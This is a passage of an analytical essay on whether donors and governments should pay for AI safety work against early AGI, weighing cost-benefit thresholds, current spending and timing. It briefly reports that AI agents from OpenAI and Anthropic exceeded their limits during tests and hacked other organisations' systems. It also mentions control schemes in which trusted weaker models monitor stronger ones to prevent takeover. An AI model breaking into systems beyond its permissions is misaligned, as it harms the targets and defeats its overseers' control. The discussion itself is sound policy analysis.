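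Governments face the same problem, because a medium-sized country that counts only its own citizens and pays the whole bill has a much weaker case than the US. Ord estimated that Shulman and Thornley's package would be worth about 25 times less to Britain, which has about a fifth of the American population and whose government uses a much lower value of life, around £2 million. Applied to a $10 billion AI programme, this would raise the break-even point from 0.0015 points to nearly 0.04, the same as the donor's threshold. Ord's factor seems a little high, because he compares the British figure with an American value of $11.8 million, while the cautious American calculation uses $7 million. Correcting for that gives a threshold of about 0.02 points.

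Countries could share the cost, though Ord replied that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach even when everybody would gain. Thornley gave a more hopeful example, the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. According to Sunstein, American officials had calculated that the US would gain by acting alone and gain more if others joined, which made it easy to start. The US might be in a similar position on AI safety if spending $10 billion on it really does lower the risk by more than 0.0015 points, but Britain seems unlikely to go first on those grounds.

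### What governments and workers can do that donors can't

A government can prepare in ways that even a very rich donor can't, such as by passing laws. METR could study Anthropic's internal data only because the company invited it in, but a government could make such access compulsory. At very little cost, a government could also promise to keep AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons and press other countries to do the same. Shulman and Thornley list such a promise among their measures against nuclear war.

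These powers matter more when the people building AI disagree about the danger. Shulman and Thornley note that, other things being equal, whoever most underestimates the danger is most likely to release a dangerous system. A donor can pay for careful research at nine companies, but a tenth could still release a dangerous system. A rule that applies to all ten addresses this risk directly, though only within the countries that adopt it.

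Donors can still pay for campaigns that ask governments to act, and this may be the best argument for giving to AI even when funding the research directly would save fewer lives per dollar than the $5,000 charity. Suppose a $10 million campaign has a 1% chance of persuading a government to adopt the $10 billion programme, and the programme lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points. On average, the campaign saves 5,000 lives at $2,000 each, compared with $5,000 a life for the charity and $20,000 for funding the research directly. This ignores whatever else the government would have done with the $10 billion. The 1% is also invented, and campaigners are not very reliable judges of their own influence. Shulman and Thornley recommend this kind of campaigning to people who care about the long-term future.

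A working year raises different questions from a donation. Lifland notes that someone may be unusually well suited to AI safety work, while someone else may struggle to contribute and do better by donating to another cause. Imagine a programme that saves lives at $20,000 each, and a researcher whose work adds $100,000 worth of progress a year that nobody else would have supplied. That saves five lives a year on average. If the same person's alternative is an ordinary job and a $20,000 donation to malaria charities, it saves four. The researcher should take the AI job, even though anyone with $20,000 to give should send it to the malaria charities. (The hard part is knowing how much of the work someone else would have done anyway.)

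Mathers' choice to work on AI and donate to help animals is also consistent, even if he doesn't think his work is the most useful thing he could do.

### Animal welfare

Some donors care about more than the number of human lives saved. Lifland roughly estimates that spending $450 on animal welfare does as much good as saving one human life, assuming it is about ten times as effective as giving to GiveWell's charities. He warns that this estimate depends heavily on how much weight one gives to different species. According to Thornley, the $9,000 that might save one human life through catastrophe prevention could instead reduce the suffering of about 12.6 million shrimp.

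To match $450 a life, a $10 billion AI programme would have to lower the risk by 0.44 percentage points. That is nearly half of a 1% risk and almost nine times a 0.05% risk. On Mathers' odds, even a $10 billion programme that removed all the danger would cost $4,000 a life. So someone with his forecast and anything like these moral weights has a straightforward reason to give to animals, at least if they count only the deaths of people now alive when judging how bad a catastrophe would be.

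Many people would find the comparison absurd. One commenter told Lifland that a normal person, asked whether to prevent the death of everyone they love or give chickens bigger cages, would answer without calculating. That's surely true, but a donor is choosing between better cages and a minute reduction in a risk that may already be small. Still, the comment is a fair warning that a ranking of causes built on moral weights for shrimp won't persuade many taxpayers, and society can decide whether AI research is worth its cost without one.

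### Estimates that put AI first

Lifland set out to test whether extinction risks deserve priority even without counting future people, and his table ranks AI above everything else. He puts the cost of saving a life by reducing AI risk at $375, against $1,000 for engineered pandemics and $1,250 for nuclear war. The AI figure rests on an old estimate by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement, that an extra $100 million a year would reduce the risk by 1%. Lifland assumes this means 1% of the existing risk and that the spending continues for 30 years. He also assumes the risk is 10%, so the total of $3 billion lowers it by 0.1 percentage points and saves eight million of eight billion people.

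With a lower starting risk, the same effort saves fewer people. If the risk is 1%, the cost rises to $3,750 a life, about the same as the charity's cost. If it is 0.05%, the cost is $75,000. Lifland's 10% covers a whole century, so people who think AGI is likely to come later can use a higher figure than the risk from early AGI alone. But then they are counting preparation for AGI whenever it comes, and much of that money might do as much good if spent later.

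Lifland describes the different causes as only "approximately" equal, meaning within a factor of 10 to 100. He is suspicious of estimates of what money can achieve, including those from people he respects who work on AI. These people may need to believe in their work to stay motivated, and those who think the problem is solvable are more likely to take it up. He would lean towards a more pessimistic figure than 80,000 Hours gives.

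Lifland's post also discusses an argument that work on extinction risks can be justified without concern for the distant future. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing the end of humanity is worth about 7,000 lives, which GiveWell's charities could save for roughly $30 million. The argument's proponent thought that $30 million could surely buy a larger reduction in risk than one in a million. Lifland didn't find that obvious. At the same rate, $3 billion would have to lower the risk by more than 0.01 percentage points, and he knew of a proposed fund that hoped to achieve that reduction for between $100 million and $1 billion. The top of that range is a third of $3 billion, a difference well within the error of any such guess.

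If the fund's target were realistic and also applied to larger sums, $10 billion would lower the risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. This would make AI or some other extinction risk the best cause for almost any donor who cares mainly about human lives. But on Mathers' odds, the total AI risk would be only 0.05 percentage points, so a reduction that large would be impossible.

*Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, takes a similar position without the arithmetic. It argues that the risks from advanced AI are so large and so neglected that they would deserve attention even on modest estimates of how many people are affected, but it is less convinced that people should work on them if the risks were very small. Donors who share this view think AI passes both tests, so the two don't conflict for them. They need evidence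 that both the risk and the return on spending are high, whereas the case for society paying holds when both are much lower.

### Counting future people

The other way to make AI a donor's priority is to count people who haven't been born. If a catastrophe would end humanity, preventing it might save many more lives than the eight billion now at stake, and counting them all can make every other cause look trivial.

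The philosopher David Thorstad argues, in his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, that the gain may be much smaller than this suggests, because another catastrophe could come along later. His simplest model assumes that every century humanity survives has the same value, v, and that every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. If humanity survives this century, it gets the value of this century plus a shrinking chance of each later one:

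v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v ÷ r

Now suppose a programme removes a fraction f of this century's risk and does nothing about later ones. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r, so the gain is

f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v

The value of reducing this century's risk is the fraction of the risk removed, multiplied by the value of one century. If the risk is 20% per century, survivors can expect five centuries. Removing a tenth of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points, so the gain is 2% of five centuries, or a tenth of a century. If the risk is only 2% per century, survivors can expect 50 centuries, but removing a tenth of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by only 0.2 points, so the gain is still a tenth of a century. Even eliminating all of this century's risk is worth no more than one century.

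People who think humanity is in great danger therefore can't also assume that survivors will enjoy an enormous future, unless they have a reason to expect the danger to pass. Some people do expect it to pass. If the risk is 20% this century but 0.01% in every later century, survivors can expect about 10,000 centuries, and removing a tenth of the present risk is worth 200 centuries, which is 2,000 times as much as before. So the argument for an overwhelming priority depends on a forecast of how safe the world will be long after AGI, and there is even less evidence for that than for when AGI will arrive.

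Thorstad's model leaves the case from present lives where it was. A disaster in the year 2400 can't reduce the value of keeping people alive in 2036, because they would be dead by 2400 anyway. Mathers mentions Thorstad as one reason to doubt that AI is the best use of effective altruists' money, and he can consistently do so while thinking that society should pay for some of it. (As Mathers reads him, Thorstad doesn't accept that the present risk is significant. He argues about what would follow if it were.)

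Future people still make a limited difference in the model. The gain from the programme would be f × r × v if only this century counted. Including later centuries makes it 1 ÷ r times as large, or five times as large if the risk is 20%. The donor's threshold for a $10 billion AI programme would then fall from 0.04 points to about 0.008, which is 0.8% of a 1% risk or 16% of a 0.05% risk. That could easily change a donor's decision if the risk is 1%, but at 0.05% the programme would still have to work very well. This also assumes that the catastrophe ends humanity, whereas one that killed five billion people might leave survivors who rebuild.

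A commenter on Lifland's post guessed that people who make extinction risk their top priority probably have to value future generations at 10 to 100 times the present one. Mathers' odds lead to a similar result. If spending $10 billion removes 5% of a 0.05% risk, it costs $80,000 per present life saved. To prefer that spending to a charity that saves a life for $5,000, a donor would have to consider the catastrophe 16 times as bad as the deaths alone. The figure rises to nearly 180 times if the alternative is animal welfare, at the equivalent of $450 per life.

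### Ord's reply

Shulman and Thornley want governments to leave this kind of reasoning aside because of the sacrifices it could require of people today. Ord disagreed, arguing that on many ordinary moral views it is especially bad for one generation to bring humanity to an end, and that few of these views require unlimited sacrifice. Someone may feel that people now alive belong to a chain of about 10,000 generations and shouldn't be the ones to break it. A person who thinks everyone matters equally, whenever they live, can still believe in limits on what a government may force its citizens to give up.

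Ord had suggested raising spending on existential risks (those that threaten humanity's whole future) at least a hundredfold, to more than the world spends on ice cream, with 1% of world output as a possible long-term goal. He thought this wasn't too different from Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion. Thornley pointed out that their figure covers ten years. It comes to about 0.14% of US GDP a year, so Ord's long-term goal is about seven times as large a share.

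Thornley accepted that some arguments about the future don't lead to extreme sacrifice, but objected that a government can't use them to decide when to stop. They provide no way to work out how much a programme must lower the risk for each $1 billion it costs, which is a real weakness when setting a budget. Cost-benefit analysis does provide an answer, though that answer depends on a guess about what the programme would achieve.

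Shulman and Thornley would still take future generations into account by counting what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons as well as for their own safety. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on projects such as well-stocked refuges, which would save few people now alive but might let survivors rebuild.

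How much people would pay is uncertain. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people thought extinction was uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills almost everyone. That share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked them to suppose that life in the future would be much better than today. Shulman and Thornley see this as a sign that more people could come to care about the distant future. It may equally mean that most people have no settled view, in which case a government that asked them for $5 a year could get almost any answer it wanted by choosing how to word the question.

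## What is already being spent

Fergusq's second objection to Chappell was that AI risk is not neglected, because companies, universities and some governments already work on it. If they already fund the most useful work, additional public money will achieve less than the earlier spending did.

Whether a problem is neglected depends on how much people spend on it relative to its size. Spending on AI safety has changed quickly. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, estimated that the world spent just over $100 million on it in 2024. (An "OOM" is an order of magnitude, so the title means that spending should be more than 1,000 times as high, a claim the post bases on Jones's paper.) The estimate is now badly out of date, and it may have been too low even for 2024, because one donor alone committed $168 million that year.

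### Donors

That donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that its commitments to AI safety and security, including training people for the field, rose to $351 million in 2025. The organization expects them to exceed $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

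The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running list of the field's main donors, covers ten other funders. Its figures add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. After Coefficient Giving, the largest expected donors in 2026 are Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich people on their giving ($350 million), and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI ($250 million). Many of these numbers are guesses. Longview's, for example, is twice the amount by which a total on its website grew in the first half of the year. Some money is also counted twice because funders give to one another, though the bulletin's compiler doesn't think this changes the overall picture much.

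Funders can also take years to spend what they commit. Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Some of the $1.8 billion is for purposes other than preventing catastrophes. The OpenAI Foundation's programme includes work on AI's effects on young people, and another funder on the list pays for work on the welfare of AI systems.

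More than half of the money expected for 2026 comes from Coefficient Giving, so the total depends heavily on one couple's fortune. The OpenAI Foundation's giving depends on OpenAI's value. If AI companies lost most of their value, much of this money could disappear, although a crash might also be a sign that AGI is further away.

### Public institutes

Governments spend much less. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models before release, advises governments on what the models can do, and has awarded more than £15 million in research grants. It began with £100 million ($135 million), more than twice the €46.5 million ($55 million) that the European Union's AI Office started with, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

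In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute, or about $161 million according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The same package includes £165 million to detect and treat dangerous infections, partly using AI, and £130 million for defences against cyberattacks. Those defences would be useful even if AGI never arrived, so they are only partly preparation for it, but they are also easier to justify to someone who thinks early AGI is very unlikely.

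The institute also runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as their makers intend. The project has over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

The closest American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts CAISI's present budget at $11 million and reports that the administration has asked Congress for $28 million for fiscal year 2027. The same request would cut NIST's total budget from about $1.85 billion to $854 million. Redwood Research, a private nonprofit, would receive about $35 million a year from its new grant, about three times CAISI's present budget.

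Congress set aside at least $55 million in 2026 for all of NIST's AI research and measurement work, including CAISI's, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. Only part of that is likely to concern safety. CAISI tests models for cyber, chemical and biological dangers, but of the five focus areas that NIST (2026) lists for it, two are about getting more people to use American AI and a third is about tracking competition with China.

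The European Commission's AI Office employs more than 140 people, but only a little over 40 work in its safety unit, Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The office plans to hire 53 more people to enforce the EU's AI law and supervise trials of new systems, according to MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*.

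The AI Office also has legal powers that donations cannot buy. Since August 2026, the EU's AI law has required companies to answer the office's requests for information and, where necessary, give it access to their models.

### What "super intelligence" policy pays for

In September 2026, President Trump ordered American agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official documents other than laws, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). The new name covers all AI, so an American policy on "super intelligence" may not concern AGI.

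Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Its stated purpose is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in the technology, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force, at its first formal meeting on 15 October, asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other uses of AI that can help or harm; and "model control and accountability". The last is closest to the fear that people might lose control of AGI.

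The meeting started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. The task force is also building a system for companies to give early warning of hacks and other incidents. Attendees didn't discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

The task force costs little because its four leaders already run other parts of the government or hold senior posts in them, and the council of advisers already existed. It could be good value if it produces a working system for reporting incidents, but it hardly adds to the number of people who can test a model or study how to control one. The Department of Justice's own task force, made public in November, will mainly coordinate prosecutions and protect American AI from misuse, according to The National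 Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

The White House accord of September may lead companies, rather than the government, to spend more on safety. The companies agreed to let independent auditors check whether their systems work as the designers intended, and to try to keep their AI from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. On 3 December the government met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026. They also promised minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

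The accord is voluntary, so how much it adds will depend on what the companies want to spend anyway.

### Whether companies will pay enough

A company has good reason to prevent accidents that would cost it money. Businesses won't hand their accounts to an AI system that deletes files or breaks into a supplier's network, and the supplier might sue. Accidents can also damage the company's reputation. OpenAI and Anthropic had to admit in 2026 that their systems had hacked other organisations during tests, and governments then came under pressure to regulate them.

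But these incentives get weaker as the possible harm gets larger, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. If each life is valued at $7 million, a cautious American figure, a catastrophe that killed five-ninths of Americans would cost about $1,300 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion could pay less than a thousandth of that, and only if courts still functioned well enough to make it pay.

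Suppose the company could spend $1 billion on extra testing and lower the chance of such a catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points. The added safety would be worth about $13 billion to Americans, before discounting, but it would protect only about $10 million of the shareholders' investment. Shareholders who cared only about their investment would refuse to pay for the tests.

Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that delays a model to test it may lose customers to one that doesn't. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to pace the development of new models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. Each company may want to be more careful but be afraid to do so alone. Their support for pacing could also be self-interested, because the leading companies would benefit from slowing down everybody behind them.

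Still, companies may pay for much useful work without meaning to prevent a catastrophe. An AI system that breaks into computers without permission is already a commercial problem, and the same fault could be far more dangerous in AGI, so fixing it early might help with both. Companies have less reason to pay for research that matters only for systems much more capable than any they sell. But some of their managers and researchers worry about catastrophe, and may spend more on preventing it than shareholders would like.

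This overlap makes company spending hard to count. An engineer who stops a model from ignoring instructions makes the product more reliable and perhaps AGI safer. Guards and passwords that keep thieves from copying a model also protect a trade secret. Many companies count filters that block insults as "safety", though these do almost nothing to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

The choice of definition can change the total by billions of dollars. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, mostly on data centres and their chips, according to figures compiled by the Financial Times. If the industry's safety work cost 0.1% of that, it would come to $725 million a year. At 1%, it would come to $7.25 billion, several times what all the donors give. Both percentages are illustrations, not estimates of what companies spend.

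### The total and the two benchmarks

Donors and the main public institutes are probably spending between $1 billion and $2.5 billion in 2026, not counting the companies' own work. This range is rough, as the table shows.

| Who pays | Low ($ million) | High ($ million) | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | 900 | 1,800 | Low: half of the year's commitments are spent within the year. High: all of them |
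| Britain | 50 | 560 | Low: only the institute's new money, over three years. High: the whole security package in one year |
| EU AI Office | 15 | 55 | Low: the safety unit's share of staff, applied to the starting budget. High: all of that budget |
| United States | 10 | 55 | Low: CAISI alone. High: all of NIST's AI research, including CAISI |
| Total | about 1,000 | about 2,500 | |

These totals leave out universities' ordinary budgets and the institutes of other countries, such as Japan and Canada. For every $1,000 that the four companies planned to invest, donors and public institutes spend between $1.40 and $3.40 on safety. This ratio doesn't show that safety spending is too low, because chips and buildings cost far more than researchers, and the size of an investment alone doesn't determine how much should be spent on its safety.

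The benchmark of $10 billion a decade, or $1 billion a year, is a better test. The world now spends at least about that much. In 2025 the donors on the list gave about $550 million, so total spending was probably below the benchmark unless the companies' own research made up the difference. Fergusq's objection, made in January 2026, was therefore weaker then than it is now.

Present spending is far below the other benchmark, 1% of GDP a year. For the United States alone, that would be about $290 billion, or between 116 and 290 times the total in the table. Even if the total included $7.25 billion for the companies, the benchmark would be about 30 times as large. But the argument for spending that much rests largely on Jones's model, which undercounts the cost, so falling short of the benchmark is weak evidence of neglect. The corrected version of his rule of thumb gave about $2.6 billion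 a year for a 0.05% risk and $52 billion for a 1% risk. The world already spends nearly the first amount if the high estimate of present spending is right, but only a small fraction of the second.

### Whether the next $10 billion is still worth spending

Society shouldn't necessarily stop at the $10 billion benchmark, because a second programme of the same size might also be worth its cost.

If donors kept giving $1.8 billion a year, they would spend $18 billion over the next decade. On the invented curve from the discussion of Jones's model, the first $10 billion removes about 5.6% of the risk, but raising the total from $18 billion to $28 billion removes only another 1.1%. For the United States to break even, $10 billion has to remove 0.15% of the risk if the risk is 1%, or 3% of it if the risk is 0.05%. The extra $10 billion would therefore be worth about seven times its cost at a 1%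 risk, but less than half its cost at Mathers' odds of 0.05%.

So the objection can change the answer for people who think early AGI is very unlikely. They can accept that society should spend something and reasonably conclude that donors already spend that much. The objection is much weaker for people who put the risk at 1%, unless they also think returns fall much faster than this curve implies.

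The calculation treats every dollar as equally useful whoever spends it, which isn't quite right, because donors can't supply a government's legal powers. At its present budget, CAISI would spend $110 million over a decade, about 1% of the $10 billion that Shulman and Thornley want the American government to spend. Even all of NIST's AI research would come to less than 6%. Someone who agrees with fergusq about research could therefore still think that governments have neglected their part of the job.

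The field may be shorter of people than of money. Coefficient Giving reports that its main limit is its own staff's time, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. It is trying to recruit, so it has some reason to emphasize this shortage. But if it is right, a government that doubled its grants tomorrow might mostly bid up the salaries of researchers already doing this work.

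## What preparation could achieve, and when to pay for it

Extra money is wasted if it can't buy anything useful. Fergusq's third objection to Chappell was that nobody can usefully study the safety of a technology that does not exist.

Ord, who takes the risk from AI very seriously, gave some of the best reasons for this view in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. He imagined someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might then discover that AI wasn't the biggest danger, that she had studied the wrong part of the problem, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord called this nearsightedness, because people see a threat more clearly as it gets closer. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done then was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

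In 2014, researchers had nothing much like AGI to experiment on. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that their AI agents had exceeded their limits during tests and broken into other organisations' systems. Researchers can now look for the cause of such behaviour, try a remedy and check whether it works.

A narrower objection remains, that AGI may work so differently from today's AI that these lessons won't apply. How much that matters depends on the kind of preparation. Some kinds are useful even if AGI never comes, some only if AGI resembles today's systems, and some only if AGI comes soon.

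### Defences that are useful without AGI

Better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics don't depend on any theory about AGI. An AGI system with harmful aims, or a person using one, would still need a way to do damage, such as attacking computers or releasing a germ. Fixing software faults makes computers harder to attack. Detecting an outbreak early gives doctors more time to contain it. Through incident reporting, a company that finds a dangerous fault can warn others to check for it in their own systems.

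Britain's October 2026 package pays for cyber defence and for detecting and treating dangerous infections, but it is too new to have measured results. Even a fall in ordinary cyberattacks wouldn't show how well the defences would work against AGI.

The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse would add tools that help people reason, such as AI systems that check claims or make forecasts. Their paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. The result is real, but it hardly shows that a cabinet with such a tool would make better decisions in an emergency.

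The ordinary benefits can justify most of the spending on this work. Suppose a $1 billion programme prevents $900 million of ordinary damage. Its effect on AGI risk then has to justify only the other $100 million. At Shulman and Thornley's cautious prices, the programme would have to remove 0.03% of a 0.05% risk, so even someone with Mathers' odds could easily support it.

### Research on today's systems

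Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as their makers intend. Evaluations test what a model can do and whether it stays within the limits set for it, so that a company can fix a dangerous model or withhold it.

According to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, the most viable ways to prevent an AI takeover rely on weaker, trusted AI systems to control stronger ones. The weaker systems help train the stronger ones, monitor their behaviour and protect the computers they might attack. This works less well if AI improves so fast that the trusted systems fall far behind.

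In its 2026 study of Anthropic, METR measured how fast AI is advancing, but not how much its own work reduces the risk. It is hard to see how anyone could measure that directly, because there are no past AGI catastrophes to count.

Research on language models could be useless if fergusq is right that AGI needs something entirely different. But if AGI comes within the ten years considered here, companies will probably have built it with methods close to those they already use.

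Suppose there is a 95% chance that AGI needs a fundamentally new approach, in which case it has only a 0.1% chance of arriving by 2036. In the other 5% of cases, present methods are enough and the chance is 20%. The total chance of AGI by 2036 is then about 1.1%, and about 91% of that comes from the cases where present methods are enough. Someone can therefore agree with fergusq about what AGI probably needs and still think that research on today's systems is the right preparation for early AGI.

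The remaining 9% may be disproportionately dangerous. Forethought notes that today's models learn from human writing, which gives them a deep understanding of human values and may make them unusually easy to train to behave well. A system trained from scratch to win strategy games might be much harder to make safe, and research on language models would probably help least with it.

### Emergency plans

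If AGI came within a few years, governments would need to know who could order a company to stop training a model, what evidence would justify the order, and how to check that the company had obeyed. Settling these questions in advance could save weeks of argument. A legal power to stop development could also prevent a catastrophe if a company discovered that it couldn't control its newest system but was afraid to stop alone.

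MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a trigger now, such as the point at which AI has automated half of the work of machine-learning researchers. Without one, each advance might look too small to count as an emergency. However, METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that people would argue about whether AI had reached the trigger, since staff guessed that AI sped up their own work by far more than METR estimated for the company.

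A government also needs some way to enforce an order to stop. Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* discusses advanced chips that would run only code approved by an authority the participating countries had chosen together. Few companies make advanced chips, which might make the scheme possible. It could fail if someone found a far cheaper way to train AI. Finished models would also need good protection against theft, because a thief could run them without the most advanced chips.

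The American Super Intelligence Force is the closest recent example of emergency planning, but it has until February 2027 to finish its work, so there is no plan to judge yet. It is also unclear what officials could do if a company refused to cooperate.

Slowing AI down could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but planning how to do it would cost a tiny fraction of that, since a few dozen officials could draft the law and rehearse the decision. The plan would need regular updating, though, because one that names today's companies and relies on today's chips might be useless by 2035.

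### Pay now or wait for a warning

Waiting saves society money if AGI turns out not to be close, and lets researchers learn more about the system they have to make safe if it is. But the warning that AGI is close may come too late for society to act.

Suppose a $10 billion programme would remove 3% of the danger from AGI. If AGI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, Shulman and Thornley's cautious prices make the programme worth about $2 trillion to Americans if AGI arrives, and nothing if it doesn't. The government can pay now, in the first half of the decade, or wait and pay only if a warning comes, in which case the programme may not be ready in time. For simplicity, assume that AGI can arrive only in the second half of the decade, that a warning always comes first, and that there are no false alarms.

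The expected net benefits, in billions of dollars, are:

| Chance of early AGI | Pay now | Wait, always ready in time | Wait, ready half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 190 | 199 | 99 |
| 1% | 10 | 19.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 9.95 | 4.95 |

At a 10% chance, waiting is better only if the programme would still be ready in time in more than about 95% of cases. At a 1% chance, that threshold falls to about 50%. At Mathers' 0.5%, paying now only breaks even, so waiting is better even if the programme would nearly always be late.

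The government could also pay for some groundwork now and the rest later. Suppose spending $1 billion on training people and drafting laws would raise the chance of being ready in time from 50% to 80%, and the full programme would still cost $10 billion after a warning. The net benefit would then be $14.9 billion at a 1% chance of early AGI and $6.95 billion at a 0.5% chance, in both cases more than from paying for everything now or from waiting. The groundwork is worth its cost if the chance of early AGI is above about one in 600.

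Those inputs are invented, but they show why someone with Mathers' odds might want society to spend something now but reject a full programme. At a 10% chance, though, paying for the full programme now is clearly better than paying only for groundwork.

False alarms make waiting less attractive. A 20% chance of the government spending $10 billion on a false warning adds about $2 billion to the average cost of waiting. Waiting becomes more attractive if it improves researchers' knowledge. If researchers learned from a warning which system to study, and this doubled what the programme could achieve, waiting would be worth $19.9 billion at a 1% chance, even if the programme were late half the time.

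### Work that takes years

Whether a warning comes in time depends on how long preparation takes. Bengio argues that governments shouldn't wait to regulate AGI until they know what it will look like, because someone might reach it by adding one more trick to present methods, and laws, regulators and treaties take many years to set up, sometimes decades. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI law in April 2021, for example, but the AI Office couldn't enforce the law's rules for general-purpose models until August 2026.

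Research can also consist of steps that people have to take in order. In his 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord compared this to building a skyscraper, where builders have to finish the structure of one floor before starting the next, so hiring ten times as many doesn't make the building go up ten times as fast. He was unsure how much this matters for AI research, because the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most. Delays that short would justify starting a few years before AGI, but not decades before. Since nobody knows when AGI will arrive, though, it may already be time to start.

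Some delays are easy to remove in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a key American meeting on authorising the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that the regulator had to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. A government could look for such rules before an emergency and decide which it could safely suspend.

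The shortage of time could get much worse if AI speeds up science. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the past century compressed into ten years, so that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. People can't learn or negotiate ten times as fast just because their technology improves at that rate.

Ord, in his 2026 essay for Forethought, doubts that a warning would settle the matter early enough. He thinks the uncertainty will probably last until events are under way, when only hasty, crude responses would be possible. He also warns ministers not to treat uncertainty as permission to believe whichever date they like. A minister who did so would be like a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because experts also find it credible that it won't erupt.

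### Extra weight for early dates

If AGI arrives in 2032, people working now will have to do nearly all the preparation, whereas if it arrives in 2060, people will have decades to prepare. Preparing for early AGI may therefore deserve more effort than its probability alone would justify.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this into a formula. He compared safety work for AI that comes within 20 years with work for AI that comes in the 50 years after that:

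value of early-AI work ÷ value of later-AI work = P × N × R

P is the chance that AI comes early divided by the chance that it comes later. N is how relevant today's work would be to early AI compared with later AI. R is the total effort people will put into the later problem divided by the total for the early one. R appears because Cotton-Barratt assumes nobody knows how hard the problem is, so each doubling of total effort adds about the same chance of success. An extra hour is then worth ten times as much on a problem that will receive a tenth of the effort.

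He asked a few colleagues for estimates. The medians were 0.22 for P, 1.5 for N and 10 for R, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, extra work on early AI was about three times as valuable, even though AI was much less likely to come early.

Cotton-Barratt also tried a model in which today's work attracts more people to the field, who then attract others. This favours work on later AI, because the field has longer to grow. He multiplied P by 3, the median estimate of the ratio of past work on later AI to past work on early AI. The result was 0.66, which makes work on later AI about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early AI. He thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models.

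His colleagues disagreed widely. Combining the lowest estimates in the first model gives 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. The formula is more useful for showing what the argument depends on than for producing an answer.

The median values of N and R make early work 15 times as valuable as its probability alone would suggest. Suppose the same factor applied today. Mathers gives AGI a 0.5% chance in the coming decade and a 24.5% chance in the rest of the century, so P is about 0.02 and early work is worth about a third as much as later work. If the chances are 10% and 70%, roughly as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel suggests, early work is worth about twice as much as later work. The factor of 15 may now be too high, because donors have begun to spend far more on AI safety and much of that money is for the near future.

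Cotton-Barratt also noticed a psychological reason why people may neglect the possibility of AI coming soon. If the chance is 1%, AI probably won't come soon, and people will then look back and think the chance was practically zero. Few researchers want to spend 20 years on work that will probably look like a waste of time, and few ministers would want to defend the spending.

### Planning for many possible dates

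Ord, writing in Forethought, recommends preparing for a wide range of dates when transformative AI might arrive. He wants governments, universities and charities to do more in case it comes soon, but suspects that people already working on AI safety may be betting too heavily on early dates.

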